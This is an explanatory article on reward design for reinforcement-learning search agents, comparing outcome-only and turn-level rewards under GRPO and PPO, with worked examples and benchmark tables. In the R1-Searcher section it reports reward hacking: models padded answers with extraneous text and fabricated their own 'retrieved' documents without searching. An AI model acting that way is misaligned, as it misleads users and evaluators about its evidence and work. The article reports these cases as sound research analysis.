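# Turn-by-turn rewards for search and tool-using agents trained by reinforcement learning

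## How search and tool agents are trained by reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by querying a search engine, reading the results and deciding whether to query again. A tool agent does the same with other programs, such as a code interpreter or a calculator. Both work in turns, in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives its response. A complete attempt, from the question to the final answer, is called a rollout. Since early 2025, researchers have trained many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

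Researchers call the score a reward, and they disagree about where in the rollout to give it. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer matches the known one. A turn reward is given for a single turn or tool call, such as a point for a query that retrieves a useful passage. It is also called a process, step-level or dense reward. Supporters of turn rewards argue that one score at the end carries too little information about a long attempt. Sceptics worry that a model will learn to collect the extra points without getting better at the task. Both arguments depend on how a training algorithm converts a reward into a change in the model.

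### One question through the loop

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Search-R1, one of the first agents of this kind, and many later systems build on its code or are compared with it. In one of their example questions, the agent has to find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. This is a multi-hop question because the agent has to find the singer before it can look up the birthplace.

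The model writes its reasoning and then a query enclosed between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the surrounding program stops the model and sends the query to a retriever over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The program pastes the top three passages into the text between another pair of markers, and the model continues with all the text so far as context. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line prompting it to rethink. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the limit of four actions.

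On the fragrance question, the trained agent first searched for information about Curious and retrieved a passage that named Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found a biography that gave it as McComb, Mississippi. A third search, for the location of McComb, returned an article about the town. The agent then answered "McComb, Mississippi", which is the gold answer (the one recorded as correct in the dataset). A comparison model trained by the same method but with no search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

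Jin and colleagues regard the third search as self-verification, but one could equally call it wasteful, since the second passage had already given the city and state. The outcome reward is the same under either interpretation.

### Scoring the final answer

Short factual answers are usually scored by exact match or F1. Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the gold answer are identical after normalisation (lower case, no punctuation, no articles) and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer. If the gold answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. The full sentence "Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi" also scores 0 on exact match, and it scores 0.44 on F1 because five of its seven words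 are not in the gold answer. "Houston" scores 0 on both.

Such a reward is appealing partly because it needs only a question, its known answer and a reliable scoring function, with no expert demonstration of how to search, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*.

Some researchers add format terms, which are small rewards for using the markers correctly. In one set of experiments in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave up to 1 for an exact match, up to 0.2 for correct format, and another 0.2 for successful execution of tool calls. Jin and colleagues rewarded only exact match, reasoning that their model already followed the format well. That was roughly true, since format correctness averaged around 0.9 over seven test sets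 when Wei and colleagues used the same outcome-only method, meaning about one output in ten still broke the rules.

### Why training skips the retrieved text

A rollout is one long string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model wrote only some of them. The rest come from the Wikipedia passages that its searches returned. The training step changes the probability that the model assigns to tokens in the rollout, and if it covered the whole string, it would also train the model to produce or avoid the Wikipedia text. The model didn't choose those tokens, so rewarding or punishing it for them adds noise at best.

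Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, so the training loss counts only the tokens the model generated. The model can still read the retrieved passages in its context.

They also trained without the mask to measure its effect. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, average exact match over the seven test sets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without, and the model trained with masking scored higher on every set. The three-billion-parameter model gained less, averaging 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without, and it did slightly worse with masking on two of the harder sets. Wei and colleagues also used masking.

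### From a reward to an update

The algorithms in this field are policy-gradient algorithms, where the "policy" is the model being trained. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the update as the product of two factors. The first is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make a given action, here a token, more likely. The second is a number that measures how good the action was. A positive number makes the token more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and the size of the number determines how strong the change is.

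The raw reward is a poor weight for each token's update. With rewards of 0 and 1, training would raise the probability of every token in a correct rollout and ignore tokens in wrong rollouts, however easy or hard the question. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its average. The result of the subtraction, called the advantage, measures how much better than expected the action or rollout did. The two standard algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

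### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same question. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for one question, scores each, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then copies the result to every token of the rollout.

Take four rollouts on the fragrance question, of which one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 and three times −0.25; their squares average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (These figures divide by the group size when averaging the squares, as in the formula that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are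 Three Operations on One Number*, use. Dividing by one less than the group size gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been 1, 1, −1, −1. A correct rollout therefore gets a larger advantage when it is the only correct one in its group. Bay and Yearick prove that for 0/1 rewards, the whole update on a question pushes the model away from the average wrong rollout and towards the average right one, with a strength equal to the standard deviation. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward therefore produces no update. Implementers usually prevent division by zero in such groups. For example, *AgentMath* (2025), which applies GRPO to mathematical reasoning with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator.

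The copying step gives every turn in a rollout the same value, whether or not the turn helped. In the correct rollout, the query that found Britney Spears, the query that found her birthplace and the perhaps pointless query about McComb all receive 1.73. Suppose that one of the wrong rollouts also began by finding Britney Spears and then misread her biography. Its good first query receives −0.58, the same as the misreading.

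GRPO can use more than one reward per rollout. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a trained scoring model rates every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings from its own step onwards. This variant did better than the outcome-only version on two mathematics benchmarks, but the experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose steps were lines of reasoning without tool calls.

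### PPO and its critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, learns its baseline by training a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. At each token, the critic reads the rollout so far and predicts the reward still to come, so each token has its own baseline and its own advantage.

The standard way to compute these advantages is generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who devised it for simulated walking robots. It starts from a quantity called the temporal-difference error. For the token at position t,

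error(t) = reward(t) + γ × value(t+1) − value(t)

where value is the critic's prediction and γ, a discount between 0 and 1, is often simply 1. With an outcome reward, reward(t) is zero everywhere except at the last token. At any earlier token the error is then just the change in the critic's forecast, positive if the agent's prospects have improved. The advantage adds up the errors from that token to the end, shrinking each by a factor of γλ for every step of distance:

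advantage(t) = error(t) + γλ × advantage(t+1)

The calculation runs from the last token to the first, which carries a reward at the end back to earlier tokens. The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how far back the reward reaches directly.

The table applies the formulas to the fragrance rollout, using γ = 1, invented critic values and one step per turn. The final answer earns a reward of 1.

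| Step | Critic's forecast before the step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Curious | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| Search for Spears's birthplace | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Search for McComb | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Final answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In every column the third search gets little or nothing, whereas GRPO would have given it as much as the other two. But this depends entirely on the critic's forecasts, which the critic must learn from the same final rewards. Schulman and colleagues describe how λ trades noise against error from the critic. At λ = 1 the advantage is the final reward minus the forecast, which is noisy but introduces no systematic error however bad the critic is. At λ = 0 the noise is much lower, but any mistake in the critic directly affects the update. With γλ at 0.95, a prediction error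 100 tokens later counts for about 0.6 per cent of its size, and tool-using rollouts easily run to many hundreds of tokens. Jin and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1.

The same training method can use turn rewards. Wei and colleagues put each one on the last token of its turn, where it enters the error for that token and is carried back to the earlier tokens. Researchers disagree about whether to put it there or add it to the final score. What to reward is a separate choice. Suppose a search gets one point if its results contain the gold answer. In the fragrance rollout, the second and third searches would each get a point, because the article on McComb, Mississippi, also contains the answer. The first search would get none, although without it the agent would not have known whom to look up.

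Both algorithms limit the size of each update by clipping, a method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The objective uses the ratio of each token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which is 0.8 to 1.2 in *Search-R1*.

Memory is one consideration in choosing between PPO and GRPO, since PPO's separate critic often doubles memory use, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Jin and colleagues tried both algorithms on four versions of Qwen2.5 with the same outcome reward. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. GRPO's final accuracy was about one percentage point higher on three of the models, and PPO's was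 eight points higher on the fourth, the seven-billion-parameter base model. Much of the later work starts from that fourth model, so when a new PPO method is compared with a GRPO baseline, the difference may come largely from the algorithm and little from the reward.

### The test sets

Papers in this area often use the same seven question-answering datasets, which Jin and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both sort into the same two groups. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA contain general factual questions, most of which can be answered with one good search. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop questions, which usually need several searches. Jin and colleagues trained on NQ and HotpotQA together, so the other five also test whether the model's skill carries over to datasets it wasn't trained on.

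On TriviaQA, a single-hop question set, a seven-billion-parameter model that received passages from one search, with no training in how to search, scored 0.585, and the trained *Search-R1* base model scored 0.638. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop set, the scores were 0.058 and 0.196. Searching several times helps far more on multi-hop questions, which require it. Scores on these questions also leave far more room for improvement, so if turn rewards help, the benefit will probably be easiest to see there.

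Bamboogle scores are imprecise because the set has only 125 questions. One more correct answer moves the score by 0.008, and at *Search-R1*'s score of 0.432, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent margin of nearly nine percentage points either way. Papers still tend to report a plain average over the seven sets, which gives those 125 questions as much weight as the thousands in NQ or HotpotQA. Ten more correct answers on Bamboogle raise the average by more than a percentage point.

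## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Researchers who reward only the final answer argue that a correct answer is the goal, so it is what they should reward. In their view, this already reinforces the queries that helped produce the answer, and there is no reason to reward the others. In early 2025, several groups gave small open models a search tool and rewarded only their final answers, and the models improved a good deal.

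### What three outcome-trained systems gained

In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues rewarded only an exact match on the final answer. Averaged over the seven test sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.181 when it answered from memory, 0.304 when it received passages from one search, and 0.431 after training. The score of the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 0.281 with one search to 0.479 after training. To see how much of the gain came from searching, they also trained the seven-billion-parameter model on the same questions without a search engine, and it reached only 0.276. The number of searches rose during training, although the reward had no term for searching.

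In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models in two stages. The first used 350 multi-hop questions and ignored whether the answer was right. It gave a reward of 0.5 if the model searched at least once and another 0.5 if it used the markers correctly. The second used about 8,100 questions, with a reward equal to the answer's F1 score, minus 2 for a format error. The researchers call both stages outcome-based because neither attaches a reward to a particular step, but the first plainly rewards a behaviour. They included the first stage because, without it, their Llama model skipped retrieval and answered directly.

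With both stages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an accuracy of 0.746 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.398 for the same model with ordinary one-shot retrieval. On MuSiQue, which was not used in training, accuracy was 0.282, compared with 0.098. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

The third system, *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025), searched the open web instead of Wikipedia. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to query a live search engine and read the pages it found. The reward was the F1 score, or −1 if the format was wrong. The 80,000 training questions came from four existing datasets, and three-quarters were multi-hop. The researchers had removed any question that the model got right at least once in ten tries without searching. The trained agent answered 64.3 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, against 42.4 per cent for a web-searching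 agent that relied on prompts alone. On MuSiQue the figures were 29.3 and 19.7 per cent.

### The arguments

The practical argument for rewarding only the final answer is that training needs just known answers and a simple check. Scoring the intermediate steps requires more, such as a list of the documents that contain the evidence or a second model to judge each query. *ReSearch* (2025), another system trained with GRPO, presents training without supervised data on reasoning steps as its main advantage.

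This advantage shrinks when answers get longer. A later paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), used F1 as the reward to train models on ASQA, a dataset with paragraph-length answers. Its seven-billion-parameter GRPO model scored 0.504 there, against 0.437 for a model trained without search. On ELI5, another long-answer dataset, which was not used in training, the two models scored 0.275 and 0.280 respectively. F1 on a paragraph measures shared vocabulary, so it is hard to tell from either comparison which model's answers were more correct. Zheng and colleagues concede that long answers may need a more sophisticated reward.

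A second argument is that the agent may find strategies its designer would not have thought to reward. Jin and colleagues kept advice on how to solve problems out of their Search-R1 prompt to see what the model learned unaided. Zheng and colleagues report that their agent learned to plan, to check answers it had found against other sources, and to rewrite queries that returned the wrong results. They support this with four selected examples and do not report how often the untrained model did the same.

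The later study's experiment on search engines is more persuasive. Jin and colleagues trained the same model four times with the same reward, changing only the quality of the search engine. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, the agent searched more and more often to make up for poor results. With a stronger engine, it settled on a moderate number of searches. A bonus for each search would have taught the first agent to keep querying a useless engine.

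Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation by training a model to imitate 4,768 good rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over three multi-hop test sets, 50.1 per cent of this model's answers contained the gold answer, against 60.6 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The model trained by imitation tended to rely on its own memory, even when it was wrong. The demonstrations came from a model of the same size, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

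Checking only the final answer also gives an agent fewer ways to game the reward than scoring every turn. For a related reason, Jin and colleagues scored Search-R1 with a fixed rule instead of a trained reward model. They argued that language models are sensitive to the particular form of the reward and that retraining a reward model takes extra computation.

Models can game a final-answer check too, and *R1-Searcher* has the clearest examples. Song and colleagues tried rewarding any answer that contained the gold answer, and the model learned to write long answers padded with extraneous material. In other runs, a model wrote its own "retrieved" documents without sending a query. The team tightened the format rules after each discovery, for instance by forbidding documents that no search had returned.

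The choice of final check also had a large effect on accuracy. When Song and colleagues rewarded an exact match with +1 and anything else with −1, only 39.7 per cent of the trained model's answers contained the gold answer. Rewarding containment raised this to 59.5 per cent, and rewarding F1 raised it to 60.6. Exact match worked well enough in Search-R1, so the damage may depend on the rest of the set-up. An F1 reward also gives an agent no reason to admit that it found nothing. Zheng and colleagues were pleased that their agent sometimes declined to answer in that situation, but a refusal earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess always scores at least as well.

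### Adding format and retrieval rewards

If the final reward is enough, adding others should make little difference. The later study by Jin and colleagues tested this with two additions.

The first was a format reward with weight f. A correctly formatted rollout earned 1 if its answer was correct and f if it was wrong. A badly formatted rollout earned 1 − f if its answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The best of the four values tried for f was 0.2 for the three-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

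The second was a retrieval reward, r, added to f when the model's answer was wrong, its format was right and the gold answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. Of the values tested for r (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), 0.1 worked best. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets for the base versions of Qwen2.5.

| Model and algorithm | Outcome reward only | Plus format reward | Plus format and retrieval rewards |
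|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The format reward helped most where outcome-only training had gone badly. With only the final reward, the small PPO model had learned almost nothing about answering multi-hop questions. It scored 0.049 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.047 for the untrained model with one search. Adding the format reward raised its MuSiQue score to 0.150 and its Bamboogle score from 0.088 to 0.323, but its score on the single-hop questions of NQ rose by only 0.022. The small model may have been unable to use the markers correctly over several turns, so it rarely earned the final reward on questions that needed several turns.

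Across all the models, including the instruction-tuned and 14-billion-parameter ones, the average score rose with the format reward in eight of twelve comparisons and fell in four. Jin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the format reward consistently improves performance, particularly for base models. For these two model sizes, the outcome-only scores match those in *Search-R1* to the third decimal on every test set, so Jin and colleagues appear to have reused them. The GRPO runs in *Search-R1* used twice the learning rate of the format-reward runs, and some of them collapsed, so part of the improvement under GRPO may come from the lower learning rate.

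The retrieval reward did not help. Performance fell in three of the four comparisons and rose by 0.003 in the other. Only the drop for the small PPO model is large, and with a single score per setting the rest could be noise. Raising r made performance worse. The paper's explanation is that the final reward already favours good queries, because a query that finds the answer makes a correct answer more likely. The paper suggests that rewarding a text match may pull the model away from the searches it would otherwise have learned to make.

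Higher values may also do harm because they leave the model little to gain from reading a retrieved passage properly. With f at 0.4 and r at 0.5, a model that retrieved the right passage but answered wrongly would earn 0.9, against 1 for a correct answer.

This is the best direct evidence for the outcome-only position, but the retrieval reward it tested was not a turn reward. The model received it at most once per rollout, whichever search had found the answer, and only when the final answer was wrong. On the fragrance question from the previous section, suppose a rollout finds Britney Spears's biography and still answers "Houston". At the weights used for the seven-billion-parameter model, it earns 0.5, and the good second query gets no more credit than the misreading that followed it. The study shows that giving failed rollouts partial credit for retrieval doesn't help, but it didn't test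 whether scoring each query separately would.

### Instability and cost

Outcome-only training can fail badly, as its own supporters report. In Search-R1, GRPO's collapse got worse with more rollouts per question. The seven-billion-parameter base model's average exact match was 0.410 with one rollout, 0.363 with three and 0.350 with five. With one rollout, there were no others to compare it with, and training was slower but steadier.

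If a model never stumbles on a successful search, the final reward has nothing to reinforce. In their later study, Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already specialised for reasoning, which followed the search format poorly and was slow to start searching. It reached 0.344 with PPO and collapsed to 0.100 with GRPO, whereas the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.434 with PPO and 0.420 with GRPO. Song and colleagues had the same problem with Llama, and their first stage works around it.

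Choosing suitable questions is part of the remedy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe in their survey, discards questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time, because attempts that all earn the same reward give no training signal. Song and colleagues sorted their questions by how many attempts an untrained model needed to get one right. Including the hardest questions, which took more than 20 attempts, raised the share of answers containing the gold answer from 58.8 to 60.8 per cent.

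Rewarding only the final answer also takes many attempts. At each training step Zheng and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 256 questions, or 4,096 in total, and the algorithm got one number per rollout. Each rollout could make up to ten tool calls, so one update to the model could require about 41,000 calls to the live web. They spread the work over 50 servers, retried failed requests and reused search results for up to seven days, partly to limit the bill for Google's search service.

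A limited supply of training questions is less of a problem. With PPO and the three-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues got an average score of 0.295 from 100 training questions, 0.373 from 1,000 and 0.384 from 10,000.

Developers of large commercial agents have published little evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning to improve its Deep Research agent, but Zheng and colleagues complained in April 2025 that the company had not disclosed the details. Most of the evidence above therefore comes from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answering short factual questions.

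Work on scaling up these agents has also found obstacles that have little to do with the reward. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a training framework for research agents, identifies the noise and instability of the live web as the main bottleneck. It therefore trains agents in a simulated copy of the web, on questions of suitable difficulty. Zheng and colleagues had earlier argued, by contrast, that an agent must train on the real web to become robust. If *LiteResearcher* is right, some failures that seem to be caused by a sparse final reward come from search engines timing out or pages failing to load, and the same noise would affect a reward on each turn.

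Jin and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to every agent. They write that software engineering, data science and tasks that combine many tools may need more sophisticated rewards and a way to assign credit over long sequences of actions.

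## Why the final-answer signal weakens over many turns

Jin and colleagues trust the final reward because a search that finds the answer makes a correct answer more likely. Critics say that over several turns this link becomes too weak to train on. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the final reward fails under GRPO. Often all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. When the rewards do differ, every turn in a rollout gets the same credit, whether it helped or not. Training then needs a great many rollouts, because each one yields a single reward no matter how much the agent did.

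Both faults can occur because they follow from the formula for GRPO's advantage. It takes experiments to measure how often they occur and how much damage they do, and that evidence is more limited.

### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

A GRPO group whose rollouts are all wrong, or all right, has zero variance and produces no update. The frequency of such groups depends on the difficulty of the question and the size of the group. If each of n rollouts is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n score the same is

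qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

Hard questions could teach the model the most, but they are also the most likely to teach it nothing, because all their rollouts often get the same final-answer reward. With five rollouts, the chance of this is 6 per cent for a question that the model gets right half the time, 59 per cent for one that it gets right one time in ten, and 90 per cent for one that it gets right one time in fifty. Sampling 16 rollouts for the one-in-ten question lowers the chance to 19 per cent, but takes more than three times as much computation.

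Wang and colleagues report that zero-variance groups made up a substantial portion of training for Qwen2.5 models of three and seven billion parameters, especially the smaller model, which struggles more with complex questions. In *TSPO*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five rollouts per question, and all-wrong groups made up at least 40 per cent of the total throughout. All-correct groups became more common during training, but they mostly replaced mixed groups rather than all-wrong ones. The model was becoming reliable on questions it could already answer some of the time, and it made little progress on the rest.

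Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*. They repeated the Search-R1 training with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and by the end about 75 per cent of the groups had zero variance in their rewards. Each training step used 512 questions with five rollouts each, so by then the rewards of about 1,900 of the 2,560 rollouts in a step had no effect on the model.

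The 75 per cent figure overstates the loss because it includes all-correct groups. A model that gets a question right five times out of five has little left to learn from it, except perhaps to search less. Some all-wrong groups are also no loss. Wang and colleagues found vague training questions that have several right answers, though the dataset accepts only one. A stronger signal from those questions would mostly be noise.

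The problem is also specific to algorithms that use the group as their baseline. PPO instead compares each rollout with its critic's prediction, so if the critic predicted a 0.2 chance of success and all the attempts fail, each still gets a negative advantage and the model still updates.

### Good searches in failed rollouts

When the rewards in a group do differ, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Liu and colleagues sort rollouts by whether any search result contained the gold answer (a retrieval hit) and whether the final answer was right. The table shows how GRPO assigns credit in a mixed group.

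| Retrieval hit? | Answer right? | Effect of the copied credit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reinforces the searches that found the evidence, and any needless ones after them |
| Yes | No | Discourages the searches that found the evidence, along with the wrong answer |
| No | Yes | Reinforces searches that found nothing, and an answer that probably came from memory |
| No | No | Discourages the failed searches and the wrong answer |

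Only the last row contains no misplaced credit. In one of the sample rollouts that Liu and colleagues print, the agent made a useful search but gave the wrong answer. It was asked for the colour of the cue ball in pool, and its search returned passages that mentioned white cue balls, red object balls, and a television cue ball with red spots. It answered "red". GRPO would discourage the search as much as the misreading. In another rollout, the agent had to name a castle in the birthplace of the performer of *The Speckless Sky*. It identified the performer as Jane Siberry, and its last search returned a passage about Casa Loma, the right castle. It then reached the turn limit without giving an answer, so the whole rollout counted as a failure.

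To see how common this is, Liu and colleagues took the model at four points in its Search-R1 training and gave it 100 questions from each of the seven test sets, with five attempts at each question. They counted the tokens that the model wrote in its search turns up to and including the first hit. The share of those tokens in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer fell from a high of 51 per cent before training to a low of 38 per cent after 900 steps, as one would expect of a model learning to use what it found.

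The opposite error grew. In correct rollouts, the share of tokens from searches after the first hit, or from rollouts with no hit, rose from 33 to 40 per cent.

Both measurements need some discounting. Liu and colleagues counted tokens without regard to the rest of the group, but a good search in a group where every answer is wrong gets no credit, positive or negative. The more zero-variance groups there are, the fewer good searches GRPO actually punishes. The paper's label for a needless search is also crude, since it covers every search after the first hit. In the fragrance example, it would count the agent's third search, for McComb, as needless even if the agent was checking its answer. Liu and colleagues say the label is a stand-in and does not establish what each search contributed.

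Ma and colleagues found still more near misses. Their model answered 41,621 of 51,713 test questions incorrectly, and in 25,645 of those cases (62 per cent) it had retrieved the gold answer. But it was right less than 20 per cent of the time, far below a trained Search-R1 agent of the same size, so it was probably unusually bad at extracting answers from its search results.

In principle, PPO can penalize a wrong answer without penalizing the useful searches before it. Take the critic forecasts from the earlier table for the fragrance question (0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9), and suppose that the agent wrongly answers "Houston". With λ = 0, the three searches get advantages of 0.3, 0.4 and 0, and the answer gets −0.9, so only the answer is penalized. With λ = 1, the setting in Search-R1, the four advantages are −0.2, −0.5, −0.9 and −0.9, so the useful searches are penalized too, though less than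 the answer. A low λ works only if the critic is accurate, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes accurate critics as notoriously hard to train on texts thousands of tokens long.

### The grounding gap

Jin and colleagues could answer that the misplaced credit averages out. A good search is punished in some rollouts and rewarded in others, but if it helps at all, the rewards should outweigh the punishments. Liu and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens.

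Take a group of n rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1. Let p be the fraction with a retrieval hit and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The grounding gap, Δ, is the accuracy of the rollouts with a hit minus the accuracy of those without. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by σ. Adding these up over the np rollouts with a hit gives

sum = np × (accuracy with a hit − group mean) / σ

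The group mean is itself a weighted average, p × (accuracy with a hit) + (1 − p) × (accuracy without). Subtracting it from the accuracy with a hit leaves (1 − p)Δ, so

sum = n × p(1 − p) × Δ / σ

The rollouts without a hit receive the same total with the opposite sign, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

Suppose four of eight rollouts had a hit, and two of those four ended in a correct answer. The total number of correct answers then depends on the other four rollouts.

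| Right answers among the four without a hit | Δ | σ | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | Sum over the four with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.484 | 1.29 | −0.77 | +1.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.484 | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.03 |

The rollouts with a hit are identical in all three rows. GRPO reinforces them as a set in the first row, has no net effect on them in the second, and penalises them in the third, although only they found the evidence.

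The accuracy gap between rollouts with and without a hit can shrink if the model often guesses right from memory, which raises accuracy without a hit, or if it misreads what it finds, which lowers accuracy with a hit. A group in which every rollout has a hit also gives no signal about searching, because the group's advantages sum to zero.

The algebra is correct, but it isn't specific to search. It holds for any yes-or-no property of a rollout, such as whether the first query contains a date. GRPO reinforces any such property in proportion to how strongly it is associated with right answers. This is acceptable if right answers are the only goal, since there is no reason to reward searching on a question where it does not raise accuracy.

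The critics have two good replies. First, a remembered answer gives the reader no source to check, and memory will fail on facts newer than the model. Second, poor reading may be temporary. A model that cannot yet use evidence gets little reward for finding it, and it cannot learn to use evidence it does not find.

Liu and colleagues caution that the identity concerns the sum of the advantages, while the actual update also depends on how strongly each token's probability responds. In their training logs, right answers without a hit made up only 2 to 3 per cent of all rollouts. Answers from memory can therefore have closed the gap only a little in most groups, so misreading is the more likely cause.

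### Evidence support before and after Search-R1 training

If outcome-only training gives too little credit for searching, a trained agent should get more answers right without getting better at finding evidence for them. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the same search tool before and after training. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column, the evidence-supported share, is the percentage of correct answers for which some search result contained the gold answer.

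| Test set | Exact match | Rollouts with a hit | Correct answers with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 16.2 → 47.2 | 59.9 → 70.3 | 89.3 → 97.4 |
| TriviaQA | 25.8 → 62.7 | 60.2 → 73.6 | 86.1 → 95.5 |
| PopQA | 16.5 → 40.3 | 43.9 → 54.9 | 88.0 → 97.5 |
| HotpotQA | 12.4 → 36.4 | 42.3 → 46.9 | 76.8 → 79.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10.7 → 34.9 | 33.6 → 33.8 | 46.7 → 55.1 |
| MuSiQue | 4.2 → 12.1 | 25.8 → 21.9 | 88.3 → 71.8 |
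| Bamboogle | 12.0 → 28.0 | 35.2 → 19.2 | 84.0 → 42.9 |
| All seven | 14.0 → 37.4 | 43.0 → 45.8 | 75.0 → 76.9 |

Exact match rose on every dataset. But on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, the trained agent found the evidence less often than the untrained one, and a smaller share of its correct answers had any support. Both are multi-hop datasets, which require several good searches in a row, and the critics would expect a single final reward to do worst on them.

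The supported share rose on the other five sets and slightly over all seven together, so the case is narrower than those two rows suggest. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a method closely related to GRPO. Its supported share rose from 89.3 to 92.3 per cent overall, and it rose on every set, including MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

The Bamboogle result also rests on very few answers. With 125 questions, the percentages correspond to 21 of 25 correct answers having support before training and 15 of 35 afterwards. The choice of questions can't explain so large a drop, but it comes from one training run, and another run might have drifted less.

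The grounding-gap identity does not directly explain the drop either. It describes the groups that GRPO trains on, which came from NQ and HotpotQA, where both the hits and the supported share went up. The problem on MuSiQue and Bamboogle arose when the model applied what it had learned to kinds of questions it had not trained on. Liu and colleagues nonetheless attribute the drift to GRPO giving a whole rollout a single advantage.

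Much of what the model learned was to give a short answer in the expected form, which raises exact match but has little to do with searching or remembering. The supported share uses a looser test that accepts any answer containing the gold answer. The figures imply that average accuracy on that test rose only from about 32 to 39 per cent, while exact match rose from 14 to 37.

The hit test, which checks whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, ignoring case, also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues ran it on the documents that annotators had marked as evidence for 90,447 HotpotQA training questions, and it missed the answer in 3.6 per cent of them. Nearly all the misses were yes-or-no questions, since a passage rarely contains the word "yes" even when it answers the question. Without those questions, the miss rate fell to 0.04 per cent.

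False alarms are harder to rule out, and the audit did not measure them. About 16 per cent of the gold answers in the training data have four characters or fewer, and nearly 10 per cent are bare numbers. Such answers can appear in a passage by coincidence. The test probably also counts a hit for almost every question whose answer is "no", because words such as "north" and "known" contain those letters. Even a genuine hit does not prove that the model used the passage, since it may have already known the answer. The test was the same before and after training, so these errors affect the measured change less than the measured level.

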